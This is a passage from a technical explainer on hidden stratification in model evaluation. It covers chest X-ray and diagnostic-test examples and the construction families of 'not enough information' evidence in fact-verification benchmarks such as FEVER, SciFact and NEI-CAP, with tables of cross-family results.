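The identity also shows how badly a model can do on one family when only its recall on the label is known. Suppose the family has share $w$ and recall $x$, and the label's other examples have recall $y$. Then $r = wx + (1-w)y$. Since $y$ can't exceed 1, $x$ is lowest when the model gets all the other examples right:

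$$x_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r-(1-w)}{w}\right)$$

| Recall on the label | Family is 5% of it | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A model can fail on every example in a family that makes up a share $w$ of a label whenever its recall on that label is no higher than $1-w$. A macro-F1 of 0.933 guarantees an F1 of at least about 0.8 on every label, but the model can still fail completely on a family that makes up a fifth of one label, as model A shows.

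The lower limit is a worst case, and real models often do better. In one set of 643 X-rays of hip fractures, a model had a recall of 0.981, so it missed about 12. Only 38 of the fractures were subtle. If all the misses had been among those, recall on them would have been 0.68, but it was actually 0.900.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The hip fracture example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced the term "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognized subsets on which a model may do much worse than its overall score suggests. A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look quite different, and the most common kinds largely determine the average score.

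Their most worrying case also involves pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewing the mistakes of a well-known type of chest X-ray model noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The team then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 on those and 0.77 on the others, against 0.87 overall. (Weighted by these shares, the two figures average 0.906 rather than 0.87, so the three comparisons probably didn't use the same X-rays without a pneumothorax.) Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed it to detect their condition.

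Barocas and colleagues discuss the same problem for groups of people. In their example, a system is always right for the 90 people in one group and always wrong for the 10 in another, so its overall accuracy is 90%. They call reporting results separately for each group "disaggregated evaluation". They point out that the practice is older than AI and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical trials to report results by race, gender and age. For medical AI, evaluation on relevant subsets is also an important requirement for FDA approval, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*.

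Construction families are easier to record than clinical or demographic groups, because whoever builds an NEI example knows how they built it and only has to write it down. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues needed a radiologist to go back over the images and record which had drains. Information about people's race or gender may be missing, wrong or sensitive.

### The argument for separate results, premise by premise

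The argument for a stratified report, one that gives results for each family, has three premises:

1. Families call for different skills.
2. Models differ in how well they do across families.
3. The mix of families in use is unknown, or differs from the test mix.

If all three hold, recall on a label doesn't show how well a model will do in use or which of two models will do better. With an estimate of the new mix of families, recall on each family shows both, provided that each family in use resembles the one in the test.

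Pneumothorax provides strong evidence for the first premise. A model can find many treated cases by spotting the chest tube, but it has to recognize the condition itself when there is no tube. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested CheXNet, a publicly available model, on pneumothoraces without tubes and on lungs that had tubes but no pneumothorax. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.59, depending on the size of the pneumothorax. When the pneumothoraces had tubes and the lungs without pneumothorax didn't, its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88.

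A gap between two groups doesn't prove that they need different skills. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. The dataset's original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal, compared with 85% of the hardware cases. The researchers attribute the low score partly to these labels and partly to the subtle appearance of the disease. Different ways of building test examples can also produce examples that need the same skill. Scoring these groups separately does little harm, but it gives two rough estimates of the same performance.

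The second premise holds for only some models. In Rueckel and colleagues' study, the gap between X-rays with and without tubes was 0.166 for Algorithm 1 but only 0.061 for Algorithm 2, which was trained on images with every pneumothorax outlined. Algorithm 2 scores higher on both groups, so changing the share of tube cases could change the size of its lead, from 0.125 if every case had a tube to 0.230 if none did, but could not reverse the ranking. A change of mix can reverse a ranking only when each model is better on a different family, as with models A and B.

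In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden stratification in commercial software from Annalise.ai, where some of them worked. The software checks whether tubes and catheters are in the right place. Its AUC for this task was 0.86 to 0.91 on the three main types of device and 0.79 to 1.00 on their subtypes. It did worst on thin catheters inserted through a vein in the arm. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model was "mostly resilient", but the subgroups had only 37 to 243 cases each, so the study could have missed moderate differences. An average can therefore be a fair summary, but checking this requires results for each subgroup.

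Medicine has studied the third premise the longest. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and long treated it as a fixed property of a test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* notes that the usual definition, the proportion of people with a disease who test positive, doesn't specify which people. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein reported that sensitivity varies with the kind of patient. Researchers now call this the spectrum effect.

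Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, give an example from 1,781 women who had both a smear test and a more thorough examination. The examination found cervical abnormalities in 285 women at referral clinics and 70 at routine screening. The smear test had detected 93% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its recall over all 355 women is therefore about 88%, which is 18 points higher than its recall at routine screening. Some of the gap came from what the pathologists already knew about their patients. When they read the slides without that information, the test detected 89% of the first group and 75% of the second.

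Similarly, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) report in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* that examining tissue under a microscope detected 96.2% of *Helicobacter pylori* infections among patients with stomach complaints in Portugal, but 66.3% in Mozambique. They suspect that a larger share of the Mozambican infections were mild, with fewer bacteria to see. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, warn against comparing figures for tests evaluated in different populations.

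The performance of AI models also varies widely between settings. CheXNet had a published AUC of 0.889 for pneumothorax, but Rudolph and colleagues measured 0.719 on emergency X-rays, none of which showed tubes. The hospital and patients also differed, so the lack of tubes may not explain the whole drop.

In fact verification, it is mostly unknown how often each kind of example occurs in practice. Qiu and colleagues chose the size of each family and did not estimate how common each kind of insufficient evidence is in real use. They note that real searches return a mixture of missing, irrelevant, partial, outdated and conflicting evidence. Their results can show that a model fails on a family, but can't be used to estimate how many wrong verdicts that failure would cause in a working system.

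### If the test mix is representative

The average over a representative test set is the right number to use if the aim is to predict how many mistakes a model will make in one setting. For example, if four-fifths of the NEI cases in some system really are easy, models A and B will make the same number of false support errors there.

The mix of NEI cases may change, though. A better search engine would return fewer off-topic passages, so a larger share of the remaining NEI cases would be hard. Model A's false support rate would then rise even though the model hadn't changed.

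Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A representative sample of hospital X-rays might well contain mostly treated pneumothoraces. A model's recall would then depend mainly on the patients for whom a miss matters least. Making the sample more representative wouldn't help, because recall counts every case equally.

A representative sample may also contain too few examples of a rare family to measure it well. With 32 of 40 hard examples correct, the 95% confidence interval for model B's recall on that family runs from about 0.65 to 0.90. Barocas and colleagues recommend sampling roughly equal numbers from each group when firm evidence of a difference is the aim. Equal sampling makes the plain average less useful, but we can still use the identity to combine the separate results with realistic weights.

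### Whether any breakdown would show differences

Another objection is that any test set can be divided in a way that makes a model look bad. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They therefore consider only groups from a limited class, defined by people's attributes and not by the classifier's errors. Similarly, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a model's worst performance on any group of a given size, but define the groups by attributes that the evaluator chooses. Without such a restriction, the worst group would be defined by the model's mistakes, and recall on it would equal the lower limit derived above.

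Construction families meet this requirement if the dataset's makers record them before anyone tests a model. Even then, observed recall will vary between families by chance. Suppose a model has a true recall of 0.8 on each of 20 families, and the test has 40 examples of each. Its lowest observed recall will typically be about 0.68, so a worst-family score can suggest a weakness that the model doesn't have. Chance can't plausibly explain a result like model A's, because a model with a true recall of 0.8 would essentially never get 0 out of 40.

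Smaller gaps are harder to judge. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient subgroups, reports that its estimates were imprecise and that it may have had too few cases to detect real differences. Barocas and colleagues recommend confidence intervals. They also distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns to test later. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

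The choice of groups can also make a model look better than it is. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports on models that detect retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The rate of missed cases differed by 43% between two age groups but by only 3% between the sexes, so a breakdown by sex alone would have missed the larger gap. A breakdown by several attributes can also hide failures if it takes them one at a time. Kearns and colleagues imagine a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects all black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race.

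A family's recall is an average, so it can hide a model's failures on an unrecorded kind of example within that family. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about properties of the image signal that don't appear in clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that failures in medical imaging don't always correspond to the information developers have.

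Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subsets. An expert can list and label the likely ones in advance, but may leave out one that matters. An expert can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how they discovered the problem with drains, but this can miss rare subsets. Finally, an algorithm can group images that the model represents similarly, and the groups' error rates can then be compared. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% of the group with few. On the shoulder, arm and hand X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subsets, with hardware visible in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

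## How "not enough information" examples are made

An annotator who labels a claim as supported or refuted can point to the sentence that decides it, but a claim labelled "not enough information" (NEI) has no such sentence. FEVER's annotators chose NEI when no amount of information in Wikipedia would have settled the claim, and they left its evidence blank. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on fighting misinformation, shows one of these entries, which consists of an annotation number followed by three nulls. A model that compares claims with evidence still needs text to compare with an NEI claim, so whoever trains or tests the model has to supply it.

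### Random sentences or nearby ones

Thorne and colleagues faced this problem when they built a baseline system for FEVER. The system finds the five Wikipedia pages closest to the claim, picks five sentences from them and passes these to a classifier, which chooses the label. Both search steps use TF-IDF, which scores texts by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The training data contained 35,639 NEI claims without evidence, so the team tried two ways of adding sentences to them. One drew a sentence at random from all of Wikipedia, and the other drew one from the page that the search ranked first for the claim, which would usually be on a related topic.

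They first tested the classifiers without the search steps, using the annotators' own evidence for supported and refuted claims. NEI claims had no such evidence, so they were presumably paired with sentences sampled the same way as in training. The better classifier was a decomposable attention model, which matches words in the claim with words in the evidence and compares them. It labelled 88.00% of claims correctly with random sentences and 80.82% with nearest-page sentences. A simpler network showed a similar gap, with 73.81% and 65.13%.

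Randomly sampled sentences made NEI examples easy for the classifier. When it read whole page introductions instead of selected sentences, its accuracy with random sampling fell to 69.05%, but its recall on NEI was still nearly perfect.

The order reversed when the search steps supplied the evidence:

| NEI training sentences | Annotators' evidence | Full system, label only | Full system, label and evidence |
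|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.00% | 50.37% | 23.53% |
| Nearest page | 80.82% | 52.09% | 32.57% |

In the last column, a correct SUPPORTED or REFUTED answer counts only if the system also found the right sentences. From the confusion matrices, Thorne and colleagues concluded that pairing NEI claims with random sentences in training had lowered recall on NEI. A search engine returns sentences related to the claim, and the training data had paired such sentences only with supported and refuted claims. The model therefore tended to answer SUPPORTED or REFUTED even when the sentences neither supported nor refuted the claim.

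The two versions are less than two points apart when only the label counts, but nine points apart when evidence is also required. The gap grows because a correct NEI answer needs no evidence and always keeps its credit, while a correct SUPPORTED answer loses credit whenever the search has missed the right sentence. The model trained on random sentences had fewer correct NEI answers, so requiring evidence lowered its score by 27 points, compared with 20 for the other.

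The simpler network didn't show the same reversal. With evidence required, its two versions scored almost the same, at 19.42% for random sentences and 19.04% for nearest-page ones. But for the better model, the team would have chosen the wrong training data if they had relied on the first test. They used nearest-page sentences in the final system, which scored 31.87% on the test set.

### Seven construction families

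Qiu and colleagues varied this choice in their evaluation protocol, NEI-CAP. For the main experiments, they built five versions of a dataset based on SciFact that differ only in the evidence in their NEI examples. They built a sixth version, also from SciFact, for separate tests. The seventh comes from HoVer, a dataset of Wikipedia claims that can only be checked by combining facts from several articles.

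Several of the rules refer to a rationale, which in SciFact is the set of sentences in an abstract that justifies a SUPPORT or REFUTE label. The first five examples below use a SciFact claim, that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies, with evidence made up to illustrate each rule. The last two are adapted from Qiu and colleagues' case studies.

| Family | Building rule | Example | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
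| Placeholder | Put a fixed marker, or nothing, in place of the evidence | "No evidence" | Format and length |
| Random irrelevant | Take evidence from an unrelated claim or document | A passage on weight-loss surgery and diabetes | The topic doesn't match |
| Position-biased | Take text outside the rationale from a predictable place | The first sentence of an abstract on aging | Sentence position |
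| BM25 near-miss | Search for text that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | An abstract on how rapamycin affects growth in fruit flies | Shared words look like support |
| Cited non-rationale | Take text outside the rationale from a paper cited for the claim | An abstract on how flies absorb rapamycin | A relevant source looks like support |
| Same-document | Take text outside the rationale from the document that holds the real evidence | Claim: removing the chemical mark H3K9me3 improves human cloning experiments. Evidence: faulty reprogramming can cause defects in cloned embryos | Leftover cues from topic and source |
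| Missing-hop | Remove one required fact from evidence that needs several | Claim: Brett Herron's team plays in two named rugby competitions. Evidence: all but one of the facts needed | Partial evidence looks complete |

The effect of a shortcut depends on how the example was built. A model that relies on the cue correctly answers NEI on examples built from placeholders, random passages or position-biased sentences, but gets the wrong answer on those built from near-misses, cited papers or missing hops, where the cue points to SUPPORT. Qiu and colleagues call the first group easy NEI and treat the rest as candidates for hard NEI until people have checked them.

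BM25 is a standard formula for ranking search results and a close relative of TF-IDF. For a claim $c$ and a document $d$, a common version is

$$\text{score}(c,d)=\sum_{t\in c}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ in the claim. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, $f(t,d)$ is how many times $t$ occurs in document $d$, $|d|$ is its length, and $L$ is the average document length. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly further repetitions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls how much the score drops for long documents. So "rapamycin" would add more than "slows", and the tenth occurrence of "rapamycin" would add less than the second.

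The formula ignores word order and meaning. A passage reporting that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies would get much the same score as one reporting that it doesn't, and neither would count as "not enough information". Qiu and colleagues therefore filtered the search results to keep only passages that seemed insufficient.

### What length and word overlap give away

Before testing any models, Qiu and colleagues checked the families for surface cues. The table gives the average length of the evidence in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its coverage, roughly the share of the claim's words that also appear in the evidence. They report the figures for placeholder, random and same-document evidence directly. The other figures follow from their averages for whole test sets, assuming that every set has the same SUPPORT and REFUTE examples.

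| Evidence | Average length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT and REFUTE examples | 265 | 67% |
| Placeholder | 2 | 0.5% |
| Position-biased | 22 | 17% |
| Random irrelevant | 182 | 9% |
| Cited non-rationale | 212 | 43% |
| BM25 near-miss | 225 | 54% |
| Same-document | 24 | 23% |

A rule that answers NEI whenever the evidence is very short would correctly label every placeholder example and probably most of the position-biased ones. The position-biased examples are meant to test for a position cue, but their evidence is less than a tenth as long as the evidence for the other labels, so a model wouldn't need to learn anything about position.

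Length is much less useful for identifying random passages, but coverage makes them easy to identify. They contain about one in eleven of the claim's words, while evidence that supports or refutes a claim contains two in three. BM25 near-misses are the closest to real evidence in both length and coverage. Their coverage is still lower on average, so a model could gain a little by treating low coverage as a sign of NEI.

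Same-document evidence comes from the right source and is on the right topic, but it is usually a single short sentence. A simple classifier using only length, number of sentences, overlap and coverage could tell it from checked BM25 and cited examples with 99.7% accuracy. So an example can be a valid case of insufficient evidence and still have an obvious surface cue. Qiu and colleagues tried to compare the families on examples matched for length and coverage, but had too few matched examples to reach a conclusion.

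### Why people have to check the hard examples

Unlike placeholders, passages that share most of a claim's words need to be checked, because they may support or refute the claim in a way that the building rule doesn't catch. Two annotators therefore read 250 candidates from the BM25 and cited families. They couldn't see how each example was built, what label it had or what any model had answered.

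They judged 223 of the 250 to be truly insufficient. In the other 27, the evidence supported the claim 14 times and refuted it 13 times, an error rate of 10.8% (95% interval 7.2% to 14.8%). If nobody had corrected the labels, a model that judged all 250 examples perfectly would have had a recall of 89.2% on NEI and a false support rate of 5.6%. Each test set in the main experiments has 61 NEI examples, so at the same error rate, six or seven would have the wrong label in a BM25 or cited test set. Same-document evidence had a lower error rate, with four errors in a separate audit of 122 examples.

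The two annotators worked independently before resolving their disagreements. The table shows how often they agreed on the 250 candidates, except that the last two rows cover only the 215 examples that both had judged insufficient. Cohen's kappa is the two-annotator counterpart of Fleiss's kappa.

| Decision | Examples | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient, supported, refuted, ambiguous or unreadable | 250 | 94.4% | 0.732 |
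| Truly insufficient or not | 250 | 94.8% | 0.743 |
| Hard or not hard | 215 | 93.0% | 0.714 |
| Subtype of insufficiency | 215 | 54.9% | 0.363 |

The kappas in the first two rows look modest next to 94% agreement because nearly all the examples are NEI. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree about 79% of the time.

The annotators agreed much less on what kind of insufficiency an example showed. The hard subtypes were evidence on the same broad topic, near-misses and partial evidence, and one passage could plausibly fit more than one of them. Of the 97 disagreements about subtype, 82 made no difference to whether the example counted as hard. The split between hard and easy is therefore fairly reliable, but a score for each subtype wouldn't be. The annotators eventually classified 195 examples as hard: 102 near-misses, 62 on the broad topic and 31 partial. Only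 54 of the 195 were in the held-out set for testing models, which would leave few examples per subtype even if the subtypes were easy to tell apart.

Wrong NEI labels also occur when annotators search for evidence and miss it. FEVER's regular annotators recorded 72% of the evidence found by expert annotators, who had no suggested time limit. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a review after a competition on the dataset, in which volunteers checked sentences that the competing systems had retrieved for 618 claims. The volunteers found 87 NEI claims that Wikipedia supported (44) or refuted (43), but only three errors among claims with the other labels. They had concentrated on claims that many systems got wrong, so 87 out of 618 probably overstates the error rate for the whole dataset.

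### Deleting part of the evidence

Another approach is to start with evidence that settles the claim and remove a part needed to settle it. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, the dataset of Wikipedia edits that includes the Prius example. One FEVER claim is that *The Endless River* is an album by a band formed in 1967. The evidence consists of one sentence that names the band as Pink Floyd and another that gives 1965 as the year it was founded. Without the second sentence, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

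Removing a whole sentence in this way produces a missing hop. The team also deleted smaller pieces, such as a date, a number, an adverb or a subordinate clause, that left the sentence grammatical. The remaining text has the same source and topic and nearly the same wording, which removes most of the cues in the NEI-CAP audit. They deleted words rather than replacing them because a new word could itself affect the model's answer.

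These examples also need checking, because the evidence may still be sufficient after part of it is removed. FEVER includes the claim that Efraim Diveroli received a federal prison sentence. Cutting "four" from evidence that he got four years in federal prison would still leave enough to support the claim. Three annotators judged 3,000 shortened examples and found the evidence insufficient in 2,225. In 692 of the others, the missing part was irrelevant to the claim, and in 83 the remaining text repeated the missing information. The annotators' agreement was high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.81).

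Atanasova and colleagues trained three models and used them to select the 3,000 examples, rather than sampling at random. They kept only examples that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence. After shortening the evidence, they chose 1,000 examples that all three classified as still having enough, 1,000 that all three classified as NEI, and 1,000 on which the models disagreed. Annotators confirmed the label in 972 of the 1,000 NEI examples, but they also found something essential missing in 430 of the 1,000 classified as having enough evidence. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the models relied on patterns in the claims or on facts from their earlier training.

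The models noticed a missing date in 63% of cases, but a missing adverb or adverbial phrase in only 21%. The difficulty of a test set made by deletion can therefore depend on what its makers delete, so "deleted evidence" may be too broad to treat as a single family.

Deletion can also be used to make training data. The team automatically shortened evidence and labelled the result NEI if two other models classified it as insufficient. With this extra training, the macro-F1 of BERT, one of the three models, rose from 58 to 75 out of 100 on the checked HoVer examples, and from 80.8 to 81.9 on HoVer's ordinary test. Some of the gain may not have come from deletion, because the extra data also included whole sentences from the evidence's document, chosen for word overlap with the claim.

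### What fact-checking datasets use

VitaminC gets its NEI examples from edits that add or remove a fact. Atanasova and colleagues describe how annotators wrote claims that the edited evidence neither supports nor refutes. HoVer has no separate NEI label because it combines refuted and NEI claims under "not supported".

SciFact's annotators read the abstracts cited for each claim and found evidence in 63% of them. The rest became NEI examples, so each one has a real abstract on a related subject. But the classifier that Wadden and colleagues built reads selected sentences rather than whole abstracts, and an NEI abstract has no rationale to select. They therefore had to choose which sentences the model would read, and they used the ones most similar to the claim by TF-IDF, much as in FEVER's nearest-page method.

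*SciFact-Open* (2022) extends the task to finding evidence in a larger collection of abstracts. Any abstract that isn't marked as supporting or refuting a claim counts as NEI by default, including abstracts with evidence that everyone has missed. The benchmark scores systems on the evidence they find, not on how well they recognize NEI.

FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that adds tables to the evidence, leaves less evidence to be invented for "not enough information" (NEI) claims. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to record the most relevant evidence they could find for these claims too, so that all three labels would be equally hard to predict. They also changed which claims count as NEI. Annotators asked themselves whether the claim would mislead them given the evidence, so "Shakira is Canadian" counts as refuted in FEVEROUS but as NEI in FEVER.

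FEVEROUS still had some weak surface cues. For example, evidence from further down a page was slightly more common with NEI claims. A bigger problem was that only 3% of the training claims were NEI. Aly and colleagues made more NEI examples by taking evidence that combined sentences and tables and removing a sentence or a whole table. When the model received the annotators' evidence, adding these examples raised its F1 on NEI from 0.09 to 0.34 and lowered its F1 on the other two labels by only 0.01 each. Although FEVEROUS had recorded evidence for every NEI claim, its baseline still depended on constructed examples to learn the label.

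*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) takes its claims from the work of professional fact-checkers. An annotator broke each claim into questions and looked for answers in the fact-checkers' sources and on the web, using search results that predated the claim. That annotator gave a verdict, and a second annotator then gave one from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the team dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed. The "not enough evidence" label went to 9.2% of the training claims and 6.2% of the test claims.

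These NEI examples come from cases where people looked for evidence and didn't find enough. They can still contain a cue, because the dataset gives "No answer could be found" as the answer to any question that annotators marked as unanswerable, which is about 4% of them. If most of these questions belong to NEI claims, a model could learn to rely on the phrase just as it would on a placeholder.

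## What models trained on one kind of missing evidence do on another

Thorne and colleagues compared two ways of supplying the evidence that FEVER's NEI claims lack. Qiu and colleagues compared five on SciFact, training a separate model on each construction family and testing every model on all five. Each test set has 76 SUPPORT, 40 REFUTE and 61 NEI examples, and only the NEI evidence differs between sets. No claim appears in both training and test data, so a model can't score well by memorizing claims.

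The main model is DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder that reads a claim together with its evidence and gives a probability for each label but doesn't write text. Qiu and colleagues trained it on each family with three different random seeds and averaged the results.

### Perfect on placeholders, zero on related passages

The table gives the F1 on NEI. Each row is a model and each column is a test.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random irrelevant | BM25 near-miss | Cited non-rationale |
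|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

The placeholder model scores zero when the evidence is a real passage of normal length, even one on the wrong topic. A benchmark that builds its training and test examples in the same way would not show this, because it would report only the five matched tests on the diagonal. In those tests, the placeholder model looks excellent at NEI and the model trained on cited papers looks mediocre.

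The result was the same when Qiu and colleagues repeated the placeholder training with five seeds on each of three encoders (DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT). All fifteen models scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both the BM25 and cited tests, where none of them ever answered NEI. This makes sense, because if every NEI example in training contains the same marker, a model can identify NEI perfectly by detecting that marker, and training doesn't push it to learn anything else about the label.

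The problem with training on random passages is less obvious, because they are ordinary scientific text. The model trained on them is nearly perfect on all three easy families and weak on both hard ones. It does worse on cited passages than on BM25 near-misses, even though cited passages share fewer words with the claim. A model that only counted shared words should find cited passages easier to recognize as NEI, so this model must have learned something besides word overlap.

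The scores of models trained on hard families vary much less from test to test, but they are also lower to begin with. A model that answered NEI to all 177 examples would get 61 right and have an NEI-F1 of 0.513. The model trained on cited papers barely beats that score on its own test and falls just short of it on BM25 near-misses. Its scores are stable across hard tests partly because they are low on all of them.

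### Macro-F1 on the same tests

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random irrelevant | BM25 near-miss | Cited non-rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.276 | 0.277 | 0.277 |
| Position-biased | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.285 | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.474 | 0.415 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.559 | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.479 |
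| Cited non-rationale | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.399 | 0.357 | 0.386 |

The choice of test can reverse a ranking. The placeholder model scores 0.125 higher than the BM25 model when the NEI examples are placeholders, but 0.252 lower when they are BM25 near-misses.

Macro-F1 can also favour the model that is worse at NEI on a single test. On the cited test, the model trained on random passages scores 0.415 and the model trained on cited passages scores 0.386, yet the first has about half the NEI-F1 of the second (0.294 against 0.578). The other two labels must make up the difference. If macro-F1 is the mean of the three F1 scores, their average is

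$$\frac{F1_{\text{SUPPORT}}+F1_{\text{REFUTE}}}{2}=\frac{3\times\text{macro-F1}-F1_{\text{NEI}}}{2}$$

| Results on the cited test | NEI-F1 | Mean F1 on SUPPORT and REFUTE | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on BM25 near-misses | 0.561 | 0.438 | 0.479 |
| Trained on random passages | 0.294 | 0.476 | 0.415 |
| Trained on cited passages | 0.578 | 0.290 | 0.386 |

The middle column would be wrong if Qiu and colleagues had calculated macro-F1 from mean precision and mean recall instead of averaging the F1 scores. For a language model that they tested separately, they report three F1 scores (0.818, 0.532 and 0.824) and a macro-F1 of 0.725, which is the mean of the three. They presumably used the same formula for the encoders.

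So the model trained on cited passages does better on NEI but worse on the other labels, probably in part because it answers NEI too often. If its NEI recall on this test is about 0.68, as it was on a set of hard examples that people had checked, then its NEI F1 of 0.578 implies that it labelled about 41 of the 116 SUPPORT and REFUTE examples NEI.

The same arithmetic shows that none of these models learned much about the other two labels. On the placeholder test, the placeholder model has a macro-F1 of 0.684. It can spot the two-word marker, so it makes no mistakes on NEI, and all its errors are confusions between SUPPORT and REFUTE. Its mean F1 on those two labels is 0.526, close to the 0.5 or so that random guessing in the right proportions would give. The highest mean F1 on those labels anywhere in the matrix is 0.577, for the model trained on random passages.

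Averaging over more tests still hides failures. The model trained on random passages has the highest average macro-F1 over the five tests, 0.607, and the model trained on cited passages has the lowest, 0.418. The next results compare these two models on examples that really are hard.

### Hard examples that people had checked

The zeros may be unreliable because some BM25 and cited examples may have the wrong label, since about one candidate in nine turned out to support or refute its claim. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran the same models on the 54 held-out examples that two annotators had confirmed as both insufficient and hard.

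| Trained on | NEI recall | False support rate | Share labelled REFUTE | Mean probability of NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 near-miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 | 0.398 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 | 0.416 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 | 0.212 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 | 0.013 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 | 0.014 |

Mislabelled examples don't explain the placeholder model's recall of zero. It found none of the 54 examples, so its true recall is unlikely to be above 6.6%. The models also rank in nearly the reverse of their order on the matched tests. The two with perfect matched scores find none of these examples, while the two with the lowest matched scores find more than two-thirds. RoBERTa and SciBERT behave similarly, with a recall of zero after placeholder training and 0.703 and 0.838, respectively, after BM25 training.

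The placeholder model labels 87% of these examples SUPPORT, which Qiu and colleagues call high-confidence misclassification. The model does treat the evidence as sufficient with high confidence, giving NEI a mean probability of only 1.3%. But the description is misleading about the choice between SUPPORT and REFUTE, which get mean probabilities of 0.540 and 0.448. If the model gave each label it chose a probability near 1, the mean for SUPPORT would be close to 0.87. The nearly even split is expected given the model's near-chance scores on those two labels.

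If a test contains only NEI examples, a model could get perfect recall by answering NEI to everything, so the 0.691 and 0.679 need to be read alongside results on claims that the evidence does settle.

### Evidence from the same document

The same-document examples don't fit the split so far between easy and hard families. Annotators confirmed 114 of them as hard. The earlier results suggest that a placeholder model should fail on them, but DeBERTa had a recall of 0.898.

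| NEI recall on same-document examples | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on placeholders | 0.898 | 0.526 | 0.000 |
| Trained on position-biased sentences | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained on random passages | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.216 |
| Trained on BM25 near-misses | 0.661 | 0.816 | 0.482 |
| Trained on cited passages | 0.988 | 0.871 | 0.731 |

For DeBERTa, BM25 training is now the worst of the five and placeholder training is well ahead of it. Nobody would conclude from this that placeholders teach a model to judge evidence. A better explanation is length, because same-document evidence is usually a single short sentence. Here is the placeholder-trained DeBERTa again, with its tests in order of how long the NEI evidence is:

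| Test | Average length of NEI evidence in tokens | NEI score |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 2 | 1.000 |
| Position-biased | 22 | 0.947 |
| Same-document | 24 | 0.898 (recall) |
| Random irrelevant | 182 | 0.000 |
| Cited non-rationale | 212 | 0.000 |
| BM25 near-miss | 225 | 0.000 |

A model that answered NEI whenever the evidence was very short would produce nearly this pattern, but there are too few length-matched examples to prove that explanation. SciBERT must also have learned something narrower from the same training data, perhaps the marker's exact wording, because it recognizes none of the same-document examples.

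A single score over all the human-checked examples would therefore mix recalls of 0.000 and 0.898 from one model, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa.

### The same claim with different evidence

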